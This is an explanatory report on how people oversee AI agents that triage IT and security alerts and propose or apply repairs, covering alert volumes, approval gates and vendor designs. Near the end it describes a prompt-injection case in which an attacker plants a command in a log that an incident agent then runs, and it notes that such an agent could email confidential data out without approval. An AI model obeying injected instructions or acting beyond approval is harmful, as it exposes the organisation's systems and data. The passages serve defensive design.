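# Human oversight of AI-driven IT alerting and automated repair when alerts outnumber reviewers

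## How IT alerts lead to repairs, and where a person can intervene

Banks, online shops and cloud providers run their services on thousands of machines and rely on monitoring software to detect problems. The software sends an automatic message, called an alert, when a measurement or event in the system meets a rule for what needs attention. An incident is an actual disruption or security breach. One incident may trigger one alert, thousands or none, and many alerts occur without an incident.

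Two kinds of team deal with these messages. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep a software service running and take turns on call, so a serious alert can wake them at night. A security operations centre (SOC) examines security alerts and responds to attacks. Both teams receive more alerts than they can read and have long used fixed rules to discard, sort and sometimes act on them. They now also use AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by choosing and running a series of tool calls, such as log queries or system commands. Companies expect people to oversee this automation, and what a person can do depends on their place in the chain from alert to repair.

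### One fault, from measurement to repair

Suppose an online shop's checkout service has a memory leak. A new release sets aside memory for every customer and never frees it, so over several hours the service fills its memory, slows down and crashes.

The chain begins with measurement. A small program on each machine records memory use, response times and error counts every few seconds. Engineers chose these measurements in advance, and an AI agent changes little here, beyond retrieving records that nobody had thought to put on a dashboard. A person's most useful check is to confirm, long before the fault, that something records this service's memory use, because otherwise the shop will learn of the leak from its customers.

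Next, a fixed rule compares the figure with a limit, say 90% of available memory for five minutes, and raises an alert. An agent can check how often the alert was false and propose a better limit, and a person can check that the new limit would still have caught last month's real faults. The Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro, an AI coding tool, has begun to work this way. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, a developer's account of his own team's system, describes an agent that drafts changes to alarm limits and says a person must review each draft.

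By now the leak has triggered many alerts. Checkout runs in forty copies, each with its own alarm, and the payment and delivery services that wait for checkout are raising alerts too. Grouping rules bundle alerts that share a service name or arrive within the same few minutes. An agent can also look up which service depends on which and link the payment alerts to checkout. The Kiro team handles part of this with ordinary software. A shared record ensures that ten agents looking at one incident file only one ticket with the team responsible. At this stage, a person might ask whether the bundle includes alerts from a second, unrelated fault.

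Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Fixed rules do this from a table, for example by dropping alerts from test machines, sending checkout alerts to the checkout team and waking someone if the severity is high. They cannot do much with ambiguous cases. For example, Somarouthu writes that a dip in availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly set alarm. His team's agent has an index of 107 written playbooks, reads in full only the one that matches the ticket, and can search an archive of earlier investigations. A person can check the severity the agent suggests and, with more effort, the alerts that the automation dismissed.

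Agents add most in diagnosis, because fixed rules seldom do more than attach a link to the relevant charts. An agent can form several explanations and run queries to eliminate them. When an alarm fired at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the Kiro agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, along with the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step. In another case, an alarm looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated units that serve requests. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another team's software. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done the same, but one could hardly have done it at night across dozens of accounts.

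The answer may still be wrong. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causes from correlations. A model could make this mistake with the checkout leak. Memory use began to climb in the hour of the new release, but an advertising campaign began in the same hour, and more customers also use more memory. An engineer could settle the question by checking whether memory use is also climbing on a machine that still runs the old release. The supplier ResolveAI reports, in a press release carried by Business News This Week (*ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*), that a single investigation by its specially trained model passed 38.8% of the time on difficult incidents, up from 6.9% before training. The rate for everyday alerts may be much higher.

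A reviewer can inspect the evidence behind an agent's claims when the agent supplies it. The Kiro agent links every claim it posts to the query behind it. The reviewer may also need to know what the agent read beforehand. One outdated line in a reference document caused errors in several tickets before a person caught it. For a time, sessions that were interrupted also saved raw ticket comments as "corrections", which later sessions treated as operational wisdom.

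The next step is remediation, an action that changes the running system to end or limit the incident. A fixed rule can restart checkout whenever its memory fills. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* contrasts this kind of prepared procedure, which runs when a specific alert fires, with an agent that examines the system's current state and selects an action. An agent might respond to the leak with a restart, more memory, a code fix, or a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier known state. A restart delays the problem by a few hours and erases some of the evidence, while a rollback removes the leak along with everything else in the release, perhaps including a security fix. Before any of these actions, a person can ask how much of the system it can affect (its blast radius) and whether anyone could reverse it.

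The last step is verification. A fixed rule clears the alert once memory use falls below the limit, which happens within seconds of a restart even though the leak is still there. An agent can keep checking whether memory use is climbing as fast as it did last week. A person can place a test order and keep the incident open until the cause is gone.

### Operations, security and two kinds of error

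Alerts in a SOC follow much the same path, though the remedy is more likely to be blocking an account or cutting a laptop off from the network. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates the tools that generate alerts from the screening that follows. Screening filters out false alarms, ranks the remaining alerts, joins related ones into an account of one attack, and uses language models to help analysts interpret the alerts. Junior analysts do the first triage, a second tier investigates, and a third hunts for intruders and reconstructs break-ins.

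A security alert may involve an intruder who is trying to look like an ordinary employee, whereas a memory leak is not deliberately hidden and usually gets worse until someone deals with it. Security and operations work overlap, since checkout could run out of memory because an attacker is flooding it with requests. An SRE who treats that as a capacity problem and adds machines relieves the symptom without stopping the attack.

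Automation on this path can make a wrong closure, which means dismissing a real alert, as when the agent closes the memory alert as the usual evening peak. It can also take a wrong action, which means making a harmful or useless change to a system, such as restarting a healthy payment database.

People can usually catch a wrong action more easily than a wrongly closed alert. A wrong action usually has visible effects, such as payments stopping, and the log records the command that caused them. Someone who notices can interrupt or undo the action, although deleted data can't be restored without a backup. A wrongly closed alert leaves the queue along with those the automation dismissed correctly, and nobody will find it without searching the closed alerts. Operations staff often get a second chance because the problem grows and triggers more urgent alerts, for example when checkout crashes.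 In a security operations center (SOC), the next sign of a missed attack may be that someone is selling a copy of the customer database.

The Kiro team deals with this by forbidding its agent to resolve tickets or change their severity. In the same week, Somarouthu writes, the team told the agent to stop asking permission before drafting a code change, since reviewing the draft serves as the approval. The ban on resolving tickets means a person must close each one, but it doesn't ensure that the person reads more than the agent's summary. If the summary wrongly calls a real problem a false alarm, an engineer may still close the ticket by mistake.

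### Three places to stand

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch it with the power to stop it, or review it afterwards.

An approval gate is a point at which the automation must wait for a person's consent before acting. The monitoring company New Relic sells an agent that works with such a gate. DQ Channels' *New Relic Autopilot Kubernetes Agent targets complex cluster incidents* reports that the agent diagnoses faults in clusters of machines, including shortages of computing resources, and writes repair code for engineers to review and run. The data company Snowflake uses a similar agent internally. Snowflake says its agent proposes a fix within 16 minutes of a data process failing, on average, and that a person always decides what goes live.

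Someone who watches lets the automation start and steps in if it goes wrong. Delta Air Lines keeps its AI agents under human supervision, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), and has built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. Using a score as the trigger rather than an engineer's judgement seems sensible, because a restart can finish before a human watcher has read the command.

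Reviewing a repair afterwards can only limit the damage and prevent a repeat. It becomes the default wherever an agent acts without asking. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes its DevOps Agent as one that "proposes or applies fixes". A supervisor can reject a fix before it takes effect only if the agent proposes it first. When AWS made the product generally available, InfoQ (2026) found many developers on Reddit asking who would be accountable for what it did.

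One person can hold several of these positions during a single incident. The Kiro engineer who reads a finished diagnosis at 2:46 is reviewing the investigation after the fact and approving the repair in advance. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what automation can do into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's scale for decisions has ten levels, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Levels 5, 6 and 7 correspond roughly to the three positions above. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it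 acts and then informs the person.

An agent's level of autonomy can therefore differ from one function to another. The Kiro agent gathers and analyses evidence with almost no human help, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Its unattended sessions have read-only access by default, and its code repairs wait for a reviewer. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, automation is high for gathering and analysing information and low for carrying out actions.

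### Two ways of relying on automation too much

A person in any of these positions can't help if they have stopped checking the system's work. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, if one diagnosis in fifty is wrong, an engineer who has approved two hundred correct diagnoses and no longer opens the queries behind new ones is complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, links complacency to handling several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most on-call shifts involve this kind of multitasking.

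Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or assuming nothing is wrong because no alert fired, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, an agent might recommend rolling back the checkout release, while a chart beside the recommendation shows that memory use began climbing the day before the release. An engineer who sees the chart and approves the rollback anyway shows automation bias.

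Researchers differ on how to distinguish complacency from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, classify by the machine's error, so wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reveals complacency. Under that scheme, a SOC analyst who misses an attack because the tool raised no alert has been complacent. The definitions used here depend instead on the person's behavior, with complacency meaning that they failed to look and automation bias meaning that they looked but deferred to the tool.

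### How far agents go in late 2026, and what people disagree about

Suppliers now offer agents for nearly every step from alert to repair, but their descriptions are sales claims, not measurements of what customers allow. ResolveAI says its agent answers the on-call page, closes what it can and escalates the rest. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview from an event with paid media coverage, in which NeuBird says its agent directs the response and calls people in when it needs their judgement. PagerDuty and Honeycomb promise less. PagerDuty's regional head told ITPro, in *'This is a massive change'*, that the company expects agents and humans to manage incidents together, and Honeycomb (2026) advertises agents that "act only within set limits".

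There are three main views on what people should do in such a system. The first is that a person should approve each change before the automation makes it. The second, supervision by exception, is that the automation should act alone within set limits, and people should see only the cases it passes on and samples of the rest. The third is that people should keep doing part of the diagnosis themselves, so that they can judge the agent's conclusions and take over when it fails.

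## Why people cannot review every alert in a large system

Supporters of all three views accept that people can't read every alert a large system raises. Researchers with access to production systems have measured how far alerts outnumber the people available to read them.

### How many alerts arrive

Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at "Company-X", an internet company with hundreds of millions of users. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese firm Tencent. Over 70% of the systems each raised at least 200 alerts a minute on average, or 288,000 a day. Four systems, which run games, office software, media and education, raised 10.7 million alerts in total over the nine days. Engineers recorded 618 incidents in the same data, or about one for every 17,000 alerts. Some systems raised tens of thousands of alerts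 a day while nothing had failed.

Security teams have similar trouble on a smaller scale. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois has a nine-member security operations centre. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts from the center's network monitor. The monitor raised 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from that December. Software automatically blocked the source of 45% of the later alerts. If all nine members had worked every day and done nothing but read the rest, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert. The true load was higher, because these figures exclude alerts from individual machines and commercial tools, which the researchers could not access.

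Only about 0.01% of those alerts came from attacks that succeeded. One attack through a previously unknown software flaw accounted for 18 of 124,154 alerts. Someone mining cryptocurrency through an internal account set off just one of 24,921.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) reports about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days on the networks of two customers of a commercial security operations center (SOC). The SOC's analysts saw fewer alerts, because the count includes alerts from rules that the SOC normally suppresses as too noisy. The SOC also defines incidents strictly, requiring that at least one step of an attack succeeded.

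*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners, 45% of whom said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Reviewing 5,000 alerts at five minutes each would take about 52 people a full eight-hour shift. The respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked for large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts in the security operations center.

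### How one fault raises thousands of alerts

A cloud service consists of many small programs that call on one another. When one fails, the programs that depend on it start to fail too, and each has its own alert rules. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined more than 4 million alerts at Huawei Cloud and describe a simple case in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*. At 06:36 a storage service raised an alert because its disk was full. Two minutes later, the database that keeps its data there raised alerts because it couldn't save changes. The disk alert was rated "major" and the database alerts were rated "critical", which is more severe, so an engineer who began with the most severe alert would have investigated the database before the full disk that caused its problem.

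One fault can raise thousands of alerts. Suppose an online shop runs forty copies of its checkout service, each with separate alert rules for memory, response time and errors. A fault that triggers every rule on every copy raises 120 alerts. If it does the same to twenty other services that depend on checkout, each with forty copies and three rules per copy, it raises another 2,400. If every rule fires again every five minutes until someone fixes the fault, the total passes 30,000 within an hour.

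Engineers call a burst of alerts an alert storm. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*, attribute these storms mainly to the size of cloud systems and the complex dependencies within them. One storm at Huawei Cloud lasted from 7 a.m. to noon and produced 2,751 alerts. A single lowest-severity warning, about the number of processes in one component, made up around 30% of the alerts each hour. Of the 18 on-call engineers whom Yang, Shen and colleagues interviewed, 17 said that storms greatly tired them, and storms came weekly or even daily.

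Many alerts don't come from a fault. At Company-X, some rules had limits so low that ordinary fluctuations kept setting them off, and one machine's scheduled restart caused a burst of alerts every night. Different engineers had also written separate rules for the same condition. One system had 59,607 active rules. Yu and colleagues explain that the company often treated a rule as valid indefinitely once someone had written it, because engineers were too busy with live incidents to improve it.

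### How many alerts a person can handle

The Huawei study estimates that an on-call team can deal with at most 200 alerts an hour from one region. Experienced engineers confirmed this estimate, but nobody tested it. At that rate, the team as a whole has 18 seconds per alert, which may be enough to recognise a familiar alert but not to investigate a new one. During the five-hour storm, the region averaged 550 alerts an hour.

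Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends that an on-call engineer handle at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because finding the cause of an average incident, fixing it and writing it up takes about six hours. The limit applies to incidents that need this full response rather than to alerts, but an engineer who handles two in a shift has no time left to read alerts that need no action.

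Refineries and chemical plants had this problem before cloud companies did, and their industry has published norms for control room alarms. Under EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for an operator, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar limits. About 150 alarms a day is acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage.

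The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 is the standard example of what happens when alarms arrive faster than people can review them. An electrical storm upset the plant in the morning. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant for hours. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate they had no realistic chance of picking out the few that indicated the cause.

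These norms cover alarms that reach a person, but many IT alerts only go into a log or to another program. If people had to read every alert, a Company-X system with 200 alerts a minute would produce 2,000 times the EEMUA rate of one every ten minutes. Removing 95% of the alerts would still leave 100 times that rate.

### Why most flagged alerts are false

In an invented example, a company receives 20,000 alerts a day, and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, every day. Of these alerts, 100 are real, so the base rate (the share of alerts that are real) is 0.5%. The company installs an AI triage system that catches 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 98% of the false ones.

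| | Passed to people | Closed by the AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| False alerts | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| Total | 493 | 19,507 | 20,000 |

The staff now have 493 alerts to read, which takes about 41 hours, or five shifts. Only 95 of them are real, so about four out of five flagged alerts are false even though the system is right about 98% of the time. This happens because false alerts outnumber real ones by 199 to 1 at the start, so when the system wrongly flags 2% of the 19,900 false alerts, it adds 398 to the list, far more than the number of real alerts.

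The same calculation works for any filter. If b is the base rate, c the share of real alerts the filter catches and f the share of false alerts it lets through, then the share of flagged alerts that are real is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

In the example, the share of flagged alerts that are real is 0.00475 / 0.02465, or 19%. Catching every real alert would raise it only to 20%. To make half of the flagged alerts real, the filter would have to dismiss about 99.5% of the false ones. At the lower base rate of 0.01% that Yang, Chen and colleagues measured, only two of the 20,000 alerts would be real, and the same filter would pass on about 210 false alerts for every real one.

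Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. More than two decades later, Ndichu and colleagues consider the problem a main cause of alert fatigue. The argument applies to any automated triage, including an AI agent, because it depends on how rare real alerts are and how often the filter is wrong, not on the technology the filter uses.

Alerts counted as false include more than the detection tool's mistakes. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is an estimate by one lead analyst, who complained that "we still have to look at them". Their interviews with 21 practitioners suggest that most such alerts are what one participant called benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches legitimate activity. For example, a rule for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run old software. At the supercomputing centre, Yang,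 Chen and colleagues classed 49% of alerts as benign triggers and at least 27% as attacks that failed. A better detector would not remove the benign triggers, because what makes them harmless is often a business decision that the detector has no record of.

### Why more staff cannot close the gap

Filling 208 shifts a day, every day of the year, would take about 345 people if each worked 220 days. Each person would read 96 alerts per shift and find a real one about once every two shifts. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear.

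Hiring enough people to review every alert is not feasible at the volumes Yu and colleagues measured. A system that raises 200 alerts a minute would need 1,000 people working at all times, and Company-X has more than a hundred such systems. A new service or one badly written rule can add thousands of alerts overnight, while a new engineer needs months to learn the system.

Dividing the alerts among more reviewers also hides the connections between alerts. If one person reviews the alert about the full disk and another reviews the database alerts, each sees only part of the problem. Someone who knows how the services depend on each other still has to combine their findings.

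Faster review reduces the workload, but not enough for people to review every alert. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university SOC that collects evidence from several systems and drafts a report for the analyst to check. Based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, they estimate that the assistant's most frequent users saved 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. In the invented example, a 50% saving would still leave 104 shifts of work a day.

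Teams that can't read every alert end up filtering them, whether they planned to or not. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole classes of alert, skim the queue by severity or rely too heavily on the tool's own score. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security operations center in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

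An AI triage system makes the filtering consistent and keeps a record of it. In the example, it also closes 19,507 alerts, five of which are real. Finding those five by reading every closed alert would take another 1,626 hours a day, so a team can only check a sample.

### How far better alert rules go

Many engineers would say that a company should fix its alert rules before it buys an AI system to sort the alerts, and there is good evidence for this. Teuwen and colleagues found that a small share of rules caused most of the alerts at the security operations center (SOC) they studied, while the vast majority never fired. Rules caused significantly more work if they relied on an indirect sign of an attack, failed to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones, or had no limit on how often they could fire. The researchers found that a SOC can correct these faults and cut the workload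 without losing coverage.

They also found that rules matching a general trait of malicious behaviour raise significantly more alerts than rules matching the details of one known attack. But the general rules should also catch more variants of an attack, so a SOC that keeps only the rules with the fewest alerts may miss attacks that differ slightly from the ones it knows. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells drop-leaf tables. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off a database-attack alert. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off because a real attack would contain the same words.

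Removing duplicate rules is the easiest way to reduce alerts. At Company-X, a group of AI agents proposed 1,174 rule changes and tested each against past alerts. Engineers accepted 375, or 32%. They accepted 81% of the proposals to remove duplicates, but only 25% of the changes to alert limits and 11% of the rules that depended on the time of day. This makes sense because removing a duplicate loses nothing, whereas a higher limit might hide a future fault. On the company's gaming system, the accepted changes removed more than 50,000 false alerts a day, about a sixth of the original 300,000.

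Merging repeated alerts would have reduced the 2,751 alerts in the Huawei storm to 200 entries, one for each rule that produced them. Reducing them further requires knowing which alerts share a cause. Huawei's engineers write rules for this based on how the services depend on one another, and they rate the method as effective. However, someone has to revise those rules whenever the services change, and Yang, Shen and colleagues note that outdated rules are hard to spot. Kuang and colleagues propose a language model that also uses the written operating procedure for each alert, because a general model lacks specific knowledge of a company's alerts.

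Teams can also raise alerts mainly on symptoms that users would notice, such as failed payments, and show high memory or processor use on a dashboard instead. Cloud services can often keep working when one machine is overloaded, so an alert about that machine may wake an engineer for a problem no customer would notice. Huawei's guidelines recommend measurements closely tied to service quality, but its engineers don't follow them strictly. Sixteen of the 18 engineers interviewed agreed that following them strictly would make diagnosis easier, though their opinion doesn't establish how many alerts the change would remove.

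Relying on symptoms alone can delay repairs. Yang, Shen and colleagues observe that a memory leak may raise only a few alerts at first, then flood the team once it has spread. If the online shop's engineers waited for failed payments, they would lose hours they could have used to fix checkout before customers noticed. A security problem may cause no symptoms at all.

Even a very good filter leaves too many alerts for people to review. The filter at Company-X adds an artificial alert that fires every minute and treats real alerts that behave like it as noise. In tests it removed 94 to 96% of alerts, compared with about 84 to 85% when only high-severity alerts were kept. On the gaming system it cut 300,000 alerts a day to about 15,000, which would still take 156 shifts a day to review at five minutes each. The filter also makes some errors, scoring 0.92 out of 1 for keeping the critical alerts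 and dropping the rest.

Company-X therefore uses a language model to judge whether the alerts left in each minute need an engineer, and the model sends nothing if they don't. Yu and colleagues report that this judgment is correct 98% of the time. The first filter is a smaller, cheaper model because running a language model on every alert would cost too much and take too long.

Roelofs and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that automated sorting could nearly eliminate false alerts from the queue. They combined many weak warning signs at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. If other companies could match this, analysts would rarely waste time on a flagged alert. But the result covers only one company, and such a test can only include attacks that someone has identified.

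Sorting alerts also can't reveal an attack that raised none. At the supercomputing centre, 4 of the 11 successful attacks could not be detected from the network alerts. To catch attacks like those, the centre would have to monitor more of its systems, which would raise more alerts.

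## The case for human approval before each change

People who want a human to approve every change would still let an agent read any log, chart or configuration file, because reading seldom harms a running system. They want the agent to get approval before changing anything because it may have mistaken a correlation for a cause or lack information that everyone on the team has, and a wrong command can do irreversible damage.

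### What an agent finds and what it misses

At QCon London in March 2026, Palcuie described incidents at Anthropic that support both halves of this position. On New Year's Eve, one of the company's models began returning more server errors than usual, and he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to investigate. Claude traced the errors to a flaw in the image-processing code, which had been live for weeks without trouble. It then found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images, and that about 200 accounts had started sending such requests at roughly the same time. Those accounts belonged to a batch of about 4,000 that someone had registered at nine a minute, and the other 3,800 had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug and not called in the account abuse team.

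Claude did much worse with a fault that recurs in Anthropic's own service. While a language model writes an answer, its servers keep intermediate results in a cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. If the cache fails, the servers must reprocess many prompts at once. On the charts, requests roughly double when the errors appear. Claude mistakes this for a rise in demand and recommends more servers, which would leave the cache broken. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He says that a note in Claude's instructions fixes this one case, but that the model still confuses correlation with causation in others.

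He concludes that "we can't trust LLMs for incident response". He works for the company that makes Claude, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. But he doesn't count how often the model is right or propose an approval rule. Where rollbacks are easy, he advises doing the rollback the model suggests and seeing whether the errors fall. He also warns that a new colleague would believe the capacity explanation immediately, so an approver without his experience might well have agreed to buy the servers.

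In Express Computer's *The rise of the intelligent agent*, a director at the software company ManageEngine says its product identifies the root cause "often with more than 80% accuracy". At that rate, up to one diagnosis in five may be wrong.

Agents also lack local knowledge. Palcuie gives the example of a team that never tested its backup database, for reasons its engineers remember but no document records. In *Earning the Right to Act*, engineers at LegalZoom, an American legal services company, describe giving a coding agent an error report and access to one program's code. When the fault lay in another program that the agent couldn't see, it would confidently repair the symptom in the first. The engineers blame every wrong fix on missing context, not a weak model. This supports human approval only if the approver has that context. Opponents can also argue that if a company can write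 the missing knowledge down, it can give it to the agent, as LegalZoom has begun to do.

The worry about permanent damage comes mostly from engineers explaining their caution. In TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Junghun Kim of Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, says that AI still makes wrong judgements during incidents and that letting it take critical actions that are hard to reverse is too risky. Krafton uses agents to help with diagnosis and paperwork and leaves the response to people.

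An attacker can also exploit an agent that acts on what it reads. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, describes an attacker who gets an application to write a malicious command into its log. The agent reads the log during an incident and runs the command. An engineer who had to approve the command first would have a chance to ask where it came from.

### Why volume need not defeat the view

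Supporters of approval can accept that there are too many alerts for people to review, because the number of approvals depends on the number of changes. Yu and colleagues counted 618 incidents at Company-X, or about 17 per system per day. If each incident needed two changes, a system's engineers would consider about 34 requests a day, compared with almost 300,000 alerts.

The Kiro team reports that 96.9% of its agent's tool calls only read data, so Somarouthu argues that "the rest can be gated". An investigation with 200 tool calls would then have about six to approve. After reading the agent's diagnosis of the Sunday morning alarm, the engineer only had to type one sentence, such as an instruction to escalate the problem.

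This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Kiro agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, so it can't make most of the changes that would need human approval. An agent allowed to make repairs would probably make a higher share of calls that change something. Somarouthu was also writing about his own team's product, on the product's website. Still, the team has a commercial reason to advertise autonomy, yet it forbids its agent to resolve tickets or change their severity, and it keeps a person in charge of the fix.

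Requiring approval for changes doesn't prevent an agent from wrongly dismissing a real alert, because the agent proposes no command for anyone to review. A team could require approval for closures too, as the Kiro team in effect does, but the number of requests would then rise with the number of alerts. Company-X's gaming system has about 15,000 alerts a day even after filtering.

### One request, step by step

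Suppose the agent investigating the online shop's memory leak attributes the leak to the afternoon's release and proposes a rollback. A well-built approval gate gives the agent no way to run the command itself. LegalZoom gives its support agent a tool for proposing changes to customer records but not one for making them. Its engineers don't rely on a written instruction to ask first, because a model that has the tool can use it anyway. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, describes another method, in which the service pauses the agent's tool call and ties the person's decision to that call.

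An approval request should state the exact command and what it will affect, for example "return all forty copies of checkout to the previous release, ten at a time". A request to "fix checkout" would let the agent choose the action after the engineer had agreed.

The agent should then present its evidence. It might show that memory use began to climb in the hour of the release and link to the query behind the chart. It should also mention the advertising campaign so that the engineer can rule it out. LegalZoom's incident agent attaches a confidence score and a list of unknowns. The company's engineers add that a label such as "speculative" is worthless if people approve without reading it.

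The expected effect describes the disruption the command will cause and how the engineer can recognise success. For checkout, this might be fewer working copies for five minutes, after which memory use should stop climbing. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the manual for its Azure SRE Agent, includes a sample request with a warning that restarting a program may interrupt service for 30 to 60 seconds.

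The request should also include steps for reversing the change. AWS says its agent's repair plans include steps to confirm that the repair worked and to reverse it if necessary. For checkout, the reviewer should be able to see from the request whether the old release can read orders saved by the new one. If it can't, the rollback may cause a worse fault than the leak.

Someone with the authority to decide must then respond. At LegalZoom, an approval counts only if it comes from a member of an authorised group, in the chat thread where the agent proposed the change. A stricter version of the rule bars people from approving changes they proposed themselves. The engineers concede that this burdens small on-call teams, and they adjust the rule for them.

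The request should expire, perhaps after ten minutes, because the system keeps changing while approval is pending. Another engineer may already have rolled checkout back. LegalZoom's software protects against this by rereading the record just before it applies an approved change and rejecting the change if the record no longer matches the one in the proposal.

If nobody answers an approval request, the safe default is to do nothing and page the next engineer, although checkout keeps leaking memory in the meantime. Silence shouldn't count as consent, as it would in some designs, because the engineer may have slept through the page. LegalZoom keeps its incident agent read-only when it runs unattended because its engineers can't count on an approval request reaching someone at the right moment during an incident. The agent can draft a code repair, but people do the remaining work.

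### Approval in Microsoft's and Amazon's agents

Microsoft and AWS both sell agents with an approval gate, but a customer of Microsoft can switch it off.

| | Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can it change systems without approval? | Yes, in Autonomous mode | No |
| Initial setting | Review mode for a new agent, Autonomous mode for a new incident response plan | No changes at all until the customer enables them |
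| Who approves | An SRE Agent Administrator | An operator |
| Limits on an approved change | The agent's permissions | The customer's permissions, AWS's list of supported operations and a ban on deletions |

In Review mode, Microsoft's agent proposes a change and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny, while in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in production, meaning the systems that customers use. But new incident response plans start in Autonomous mode, so if an administrator overlooks the setting, the agent may change production systems without approval.

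Review mode applies only to operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails, post messages and query outside data without approval. Commands that only read data also run immediately. An agent that followed a malicious instruction in a log could therefore read confidential data and email it to someone without approval. Customers can prevent this by setting rules that allow, block or require approval for each tool. Microsoft's *Run modes*, the version of the guide on its Learn site, adds that an agent without the necessary permission must ask a person for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode.

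On 25 August 2026, AWS gave its agent the ability to make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature three days later and quotes the company's documentation. A customer has to assign the agent a set of permissions and then turn the feature on. AWS's ready-made set, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, covers nearly every service except those that manage identities and credentials, which Takayama considers rather broad. These permissions set the maximum the agent can be allowed to do. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials only for that operation on those resources. It refuses to delete anything or to loosen certain limits on permissions, even if the operator agrees.

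Takayama tried it on two staged faults. In one, he deleted a firewall rule so that an application lost contact with its database. The agent produced a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because AWS's list didn't include the operation that restores the rule. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. One success with a prepared fault is weak evidence of how the approval step would work during a real overnight incident.

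In July 2025, Microsoft told customers that its agent needed their approval for any action it took on their behalf. In December 2025, AWS still advised customers to give its agent read-only permissions. Both companies have since loosened their rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Supporters of approval can also appeal to European law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Suppliers must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. An approval step that shows reviewers the evidence for each proposed change would serve all of these aims.

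But the Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The powers to reverse an output and stop the system would make little sense if every action needed approval first. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Because the legislators wrote no such rule for infrastructure, it is hard to read a general duty of approval into the rest of the article.

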